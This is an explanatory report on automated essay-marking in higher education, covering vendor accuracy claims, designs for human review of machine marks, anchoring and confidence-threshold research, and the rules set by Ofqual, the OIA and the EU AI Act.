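In November 2026 the American company CoGrader announced that its scorer came within one point of the official mark on 98.3% of 1,764 answers from the Texas tests. The figure was 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays (EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point*, 2026). In the spring 2024 reading and writing tests, short answers were worth only one or two marks, so a program that gave every short answer one mark would have beaten CoGrader's 99.7%.

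The exact match rate of 80.4% is more useful to a buyer. CoGrader compares it with 63% to 75% for two trained human markers. But the test answers came from published scoring guides and training materials for markers, which probably contain clearer examples of each mark than ordinary scripts do. The scorer's instructions also include the published guides as calibration material. The company does not say in its announcement whether it kept the test answers out of this material, so the instructions may have included some of them with their official marks.

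CoGrader also claims that teachers can save up to six hours on 130 essays by spending two or three minutes on each instead of five. In its announcement, CoGrader presents this as a calculation and mentions no timed trial. Two minutes is a short time to read an essay and check its mark.

In the University of Birmingham's *New AI platform to mark essays in all subjects*, the chief executive of Graide, one of the platforms in Jisc's trial, says that a "deliberately small trial" proves the platform can mark effectively with as few as 15 essays. The system agreed completely with teachers on essays about *Othello*. If the test also had 15 essays, complete agreement would still be consistent with a true error rate of 18%.

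The same announcement gives an average accuracy of 99% "when considering their confidence threshold", which suggests that the figure excludes essays the system was unsure about. A buyer needs to know how many essays were excluded, because a lecturer would have to mark those.

Selection for a trial is even weaker evidence. Surrey Research Park's *KEATH.ai Selected for National AI in Assessment Pilot Led by Jisc* (2025) announces that KEATH.ai's platform was one of three that Jisc chose. Jisc evidently thought the platform was worth testing, but it chose the platform before there were any results.

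Averages can also hide errors in individual students' scores. FutureEd, an American education think tank, describes research by a team led by Tamara Tate in which ChatGPT's scores did not differ from human scores across a whole population of essays, but were less accurate for individual students. Tate advises schools to ask vendors how often the scorer gives an essay exactly the same score as a human marker, and how often it comes within one point. A university should ask for the human and machine marks for every test script, along with the model version and where the scripts came from. It can then calculate the errors in each grade band and compare the scorer with a program that gives everyone the same mark.

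## Human review of machine marks and the rules that require it

Even an automatic scorer that passes a careful trial will give some students the wrong mark. Most universities that use automatic scoring therefore have a person check the marks, and the rules for some qualifications require it. The number of errors that person catches depends on how much of the work they read and whether they read it before or after seeing the machine's mark.

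### What each arrangement costs

Suppose a department has 400 essays, and a lecturer needs 15 minutes to mark one properly.

| Arrangement | Lecturers' time | How a machine error reaches a student |
|---|---|---|
| A lecturer checks every machine mark | 100 hours with full reading, 33 at five minutes an essay | The lecturer accepts the wrong mark |
| A lecturer and the machine mark independently, and a second lecturer settles large differences | 110 hours if one essay in ten needs a second reading | The second lecturer sides with the machine |
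| The machine checks marks that lecturers have already given | 100 hours, plus any re-reading | A lecturer changes a correct mark because the machine disagreed |
| Only uncertain answers go to a lecturer | 40 hours if 40% are uncertain | The scorer is confident and wrong |

Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, compared similar arrangements in a January 2026 working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*. In it, Joanna Williamson (not the Williamson who co-wrote the 2012 thresholds) sees "no efficiency gain" in having a person review every machine mark. A reviewer who forms an independent view has to read the whole answer and apply the mark scheme, which is the same work as marking it.

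This argument is convincing for school exams, where markers mostly give marks rather than comments, but less so for university coursework. A lecturer could read every essay in full and still save time by editing machine-drafted comments instead of writing their own. EduMark AI saved Queen Mary's markers a good deal of time, but it is unclear how much of that came from faster writing and how much from less careful reading.

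A department can also divide the work by criterion, for example by having the machine mark referencing and a lecturer mark the argument. Williamson warns that students may then earn marks twice for the same quality.

### When the reviewer sees the machine's mark first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. Williamson lists it as a risk of reviewing machine marks, and adds that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it. The danger is greatest when most of the material is correct and the process lets the reviewer skip the thinking. A lecturer who has just confirmed 30 sensible marks has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

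*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, PNAS Nexus) tested how well teachers correct a wrong mark. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, beside a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which should have received 8, and others saw work with one, which should have received 2. The researchers attributed the 5 at random to either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

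| Suggested mark of 5 | Right mark | Average distance from the right mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from AI. The published figure is a gap 22% larger, after adjusting for differences between teachers such as age, subject and county. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by only 14%. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from about 8% to 36%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

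For the generous mark, the label made no statistically significant difference. It may still have had an effect, because the interval runs from 0.63 marks closer to the right answer with the AI label to 0.41 marks further away, a range that includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and generous cases when they analysed all the teachers together.

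The error that remained after review matters more than the label. The suggested mark was three marks out, and with either label the average mark after review was still between 1.4 and 1.9 marks out, although the teachers could see which answers were right. Some teachers may have disagreed that every correct answer deserved two marks. The experiment also had no group that marked the work without a suggested mark, so it can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring.

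Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they saw it as competent and responsible. This is doubtful, since they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether the marking was harsh or generous. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the choice may have influenced the ratings. The effect appeared larger among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, and among those who taught humanities, but some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

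Wonkhe's Jim Dickinson concludes from the experiment that teachers defer to AI in the direction that hurts students. This is a fair reading of the label's effect, although overall teachers left larger errors in the generous marks. At university, the strongest students are probably most at risk from uncorrected harsh marks, because the language models in Corsi and colleagues' study gave First-class psychology work about 12 marks too few. If a reviewer closed only half of that gap, an essay worth 75 that a model marked at 63 would get 69, still an upper second.

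That calculation relies on a result from schoolteachers who marked one short exercise in an online survey. Lecturers may take more care over their own students' work, but they have no list of which parts of an essay are right.

### Marking independently, and checking human marks by machine

A lecturer who records a mark before seeing the machine's cannot anchor on it. If the two marks differ by more than an agreed amount, another lecturer reads the work, preferably without seeing either mark. Williamson favours this design because it avoids anchoring and shows when a marker needs attention. She adds that whoever settles the differences must understand the errors that people and machines typically make, and that the department should monitor whether the process flags some groups of students more often than others.

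Ofqual bases its case for using AI as a check on how school exams are marked now. Boards lack the time and money to mark every script twice, so most scripts get one human mark, and a second person sees them only in a sample check or after a challenge. A machine can give every script a second mark cheaply. A wrong machine mark usually leads only to a re-reading, so the board needs less evidence of accuracy than it would for a machine that marks alone. A series of disagreements can also show that a marker needs more training in the mark scheme.

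How well the check works depends on the scorer. With the compression in Corsi and colleagues' results, an essay that a lecturer marks at 75 gets about 64 from the models, and one marked at 62 gets about 60. If the department re-reads every essay whose two marks differ by more than 10, it will re-read more than half of the essays the lecturer marked at 75 but only about one in twenty of those marked at 62. It would spend most of its effort on First-class work that the lecturer had marked correctly.

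The department could allow for compression by flagging a 75 only when the machine mark is far from the 64 it usually gives such essays. But an essay worth 62 that a lecturer had wrongly marked at 75 would seldom stand out, because the machine would give it about 60. The machine barely separates good essays from average ones, so it is a poor check on the marks of either. The method suits structured exams better, such as the thermodynamics paper at ETH Zurich, where the machine totals were not compressed.

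### Sending only uncertain answers to a person

A university can save more time by accepting marks with high confidence scores without human review. The scorer gives each mark a confidence score between 0 and 1, which ideally equals the probability that the mark is right. The lecturer chooses a cut-off, and every answer with a confidence score below it goes to a person.

To choose the cut-off, the lecturer needs trial answers that people and the scorer have both marked. Suppose there are 100, and the scorer gets 18 wrong.

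| Confidence | Answers | Wrong marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 40 | 2 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 25 | 3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 6 |
| Below 0.6 | 15 | 7 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, a person marks 15 answers, and the machine gets 11 of the other 85 wrong, or 13%. With a cut-off of 0.8, the person marks 35, and the machine gets 5 of the other 65 wrong, or 8%. At 0.9, the person marks 60, and the machine gets 2 of the other 40 wrong, or 5%. The lecturer picks the lowest cut-off with a tolerable error rate and checks that rate on other marked answers before using it.

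Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, measured this trade-off on 4,562 school science answers from SciEntsBank, each marked correct or incorrect. The scorer was gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable model from OpenAI. The researchers estimated its confidence in three ways: they asked the model to state it, calculated the probability the model assigned to its verdict, and ran the model repeatedly to see how often the verdict stayed the same.

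The researchers also used a program to group human-marked answers by meaning, then measured how mixed the marks in each group were. If people had marked half of a group correct and half incorrect, a new answer in that group was probably hard to mark. A second program combined this measure with the three confidence scores and the length of the answer. It learned how to weigh them from the human marks on a tenth of the answers, about 456, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

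When the scorer marked every answer, it was right on 70.4% of them. When people marked the 40% it was least certain about, it was right on about 90% of the rest. Out of 100 answers, it would therefore get about 6 wrong instead of about 30. That is a large improvement, but an error in one of every ten machine marks is still too many for work that counts towards a degree.

The saving is also smaller than it looks, because people would mark the 456 training answers as well as 40% of the rest, or 46% of the whole collection. About 60% of the referred answers had the wrong machine mark, so reversing the mark on every referred answer would have been more accurate than keeping it. The combined score therefore seems to act partly as a second scorer, trained on the 456 marked answers. A course with only 50 marked answers for training might gain much less.

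A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the marks with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Cong and colleagues adjusted every method on the same training answers, then divided the confidence scores into bands and compared confidence with accuracy in each band.

| Source of the confidence score | Average gap | Gap in the worst band |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.05 | 0.26 |
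| Probability of the verdict | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Agreement between repeated runs | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Combined, without the grouping of answers | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Combined, with the grouping of answers | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Agreement between repeated runs had the smallest average gap but the largest maximum gap, so a lecturer who looked only at the average could choose a cut-off in the band where the scores are misleading. The model's stated confidence was too high in the middle of the range. Cong and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, so the best models of late 2026 may be better calibrated. However, the three stronger models in Corsi and colleagues' study gave nearly the same confidence to every essay, which makes a cut-off useless.

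A wrong mark goes straight to the student if the scorer's confidence in it is high. In the invented trial, two of the 40 marks with confidence above 0.9 were wrong, and the lecturer could be certain of catching both only by marking every answer. A second model may not help, because models share many of their errors. Re-marking a random sample of the confident marks helps somewhat, but re-marking ten of the 40 gives only a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two errors.

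Such errors also tend to come in groups. If the scorer confidently rejects "sugar draws the water in", every student whose lecturer taught osmosis with sugar loses the mark. Williamson asks what should happen once somebody finds such an error. If the department can explain it, people can re-mark the answers with that wording. If not, they may have to re-mark every answer that wasn't referred to a person. Even without errors, referral means that people mark some answers and the machine marks others, perhaps to slightly different standards. Students may complain about marks that are too low but probably won't report marks that are too high.

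### Ofqual's rule and whom it binds

In September 2023 Ofqual told all the awarding organisations it regulates that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) gives two reasons in its policy on AI: its rules require human judgement in marking, and AI could introduce bias, inaccuracy and marks that nobody can explain. The policy allows AI to support and check human marking.

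The bar on AI as the sole marker follows from Ofqual's *Section J*, which defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from one of the regulated organisations, points out that software cannot meet this definition. It also applies the bar to colleges that mark their own students' work for its qualifications. A more accurate automatic scorer would still not comply, because it would not be a person. Ofqual would have to change its rules to allow one as the sole marker, and it says it may change them as evidence develops.

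It is also not settled how much a person has to do before the AI stops being the sole marker. Williamson calls this a key question for regulation. She cites a legal argument that the system remains the decision-maker if the person simply signs off on whatever it produces.

Williamson describes an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that demanding explanations from AI sets a double standard, since human markers cannot fully explain their marks either. He also describes Maclure's reply that institutions have procedures to catch individual errors, as courts do for judges and exam boards do for markers, so they do not rely on one person's reasoning. This reply is a good reason not to let an automatic scorer mark unchecked, but a weaker reason to rule out AI marking altogether, because an institution could build similar procedures for a machine.

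Ofqual's bar does not cover university degrees. The *Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009) state that a regulated qualification must not be a foundation, first or higher degree, and the current Act still excludes them. The education minister MacAlister (2026) said in *Higher Education*, a written answer to Parliament, that universities are responsible for their own AI policies.

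Condition B4 of the Office for Students' *Regulatory framework*, which binds registered universities in England, requires each assessment to be "valid and reliable" but does not specify who or what must do the marking. A university that let an untested automatic scorer set degree marks could find it hard to show that it met this condition, even if a lecturer had signed every mark.

### Academic judgement and student complaints

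Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA cannot consider a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". A student can therefore complain that the university lost two pages of an essay, but not that the essay deserved 68 instead of 62.

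Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that machine marking could weaken this protection. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where the opinion of an academic expert is essential, and a decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it. The OIA can examine the fairness of procedures and questions of fact, including who or what decided a mark. If a model decided the mark and a lecturer clicked "confirm", the student can argue that no expert formed an opinion, and so there is no academic judgement to protect.

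In an OIA case summary from July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than the output of an AI detector. A university that openly uses a scorer could not make the same denial, and would have to show what the lecturer did after the machine produced a mark.

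The argument seems right for essays, but Dickinson cites no case in which the OIA has applied it to a machine mark. The argument is much weaker for questions with a fixed answer. Machines have long marked multiple-choice tests, and as Williamson explains, the academic judgement in those tests goes into writing the questions and the key. A lecturer who decides in advance that "salt" is acceptable in an osmosis answer has exercised judgement, even if software then applies the decision. With an essay, much of the judgement takes place during the marking. If the OIA upheld a complaint, it would probably ask the university to have the work marked properly rather than choose a mark itself.

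Universities can protect themselves by keeping evidence that a lecturer judged each essay. A lecturer who records a mark and a sentence of reasons before seeing the machine's mark has clearly formed an opinion. Reading a 1,500-word essay takes about six minutes, so a lecturer who confirms 60 of them in an hour has not judged each one. The OIA's *Casework note: complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* also states that universities are responsible for making their assessments fair, valid and reliable, so a student might challenge the use of an untested scorer on procedural grounds even if a lecturer signed the marks.

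### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 permits automatic marking but treats much of it as high-risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at all levels of education, including university.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the institution that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Neither article requires a person to re-mark every answer, so a university could comply by referring only uncertain answers to lecturers,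 provided the oversight worked.

Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk from the high-risk duties, unless they profile individuals. One exemption covers software that looks for departures from earlier human decisions and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of a tool that checks a teacher's completed grades for inconsistencies. A scorer that checks marks after lecturers have given them may therefore be exempt, but one that drafts marks for lecturers to confirm probably would not be.

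The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act binds institutions and developers in the EU, and some outside it if people use the system's output in the EU. It does not bind a British university that uses a scorer only for students in Britain, but it would if the university used the same scorer at a campus in Greece.
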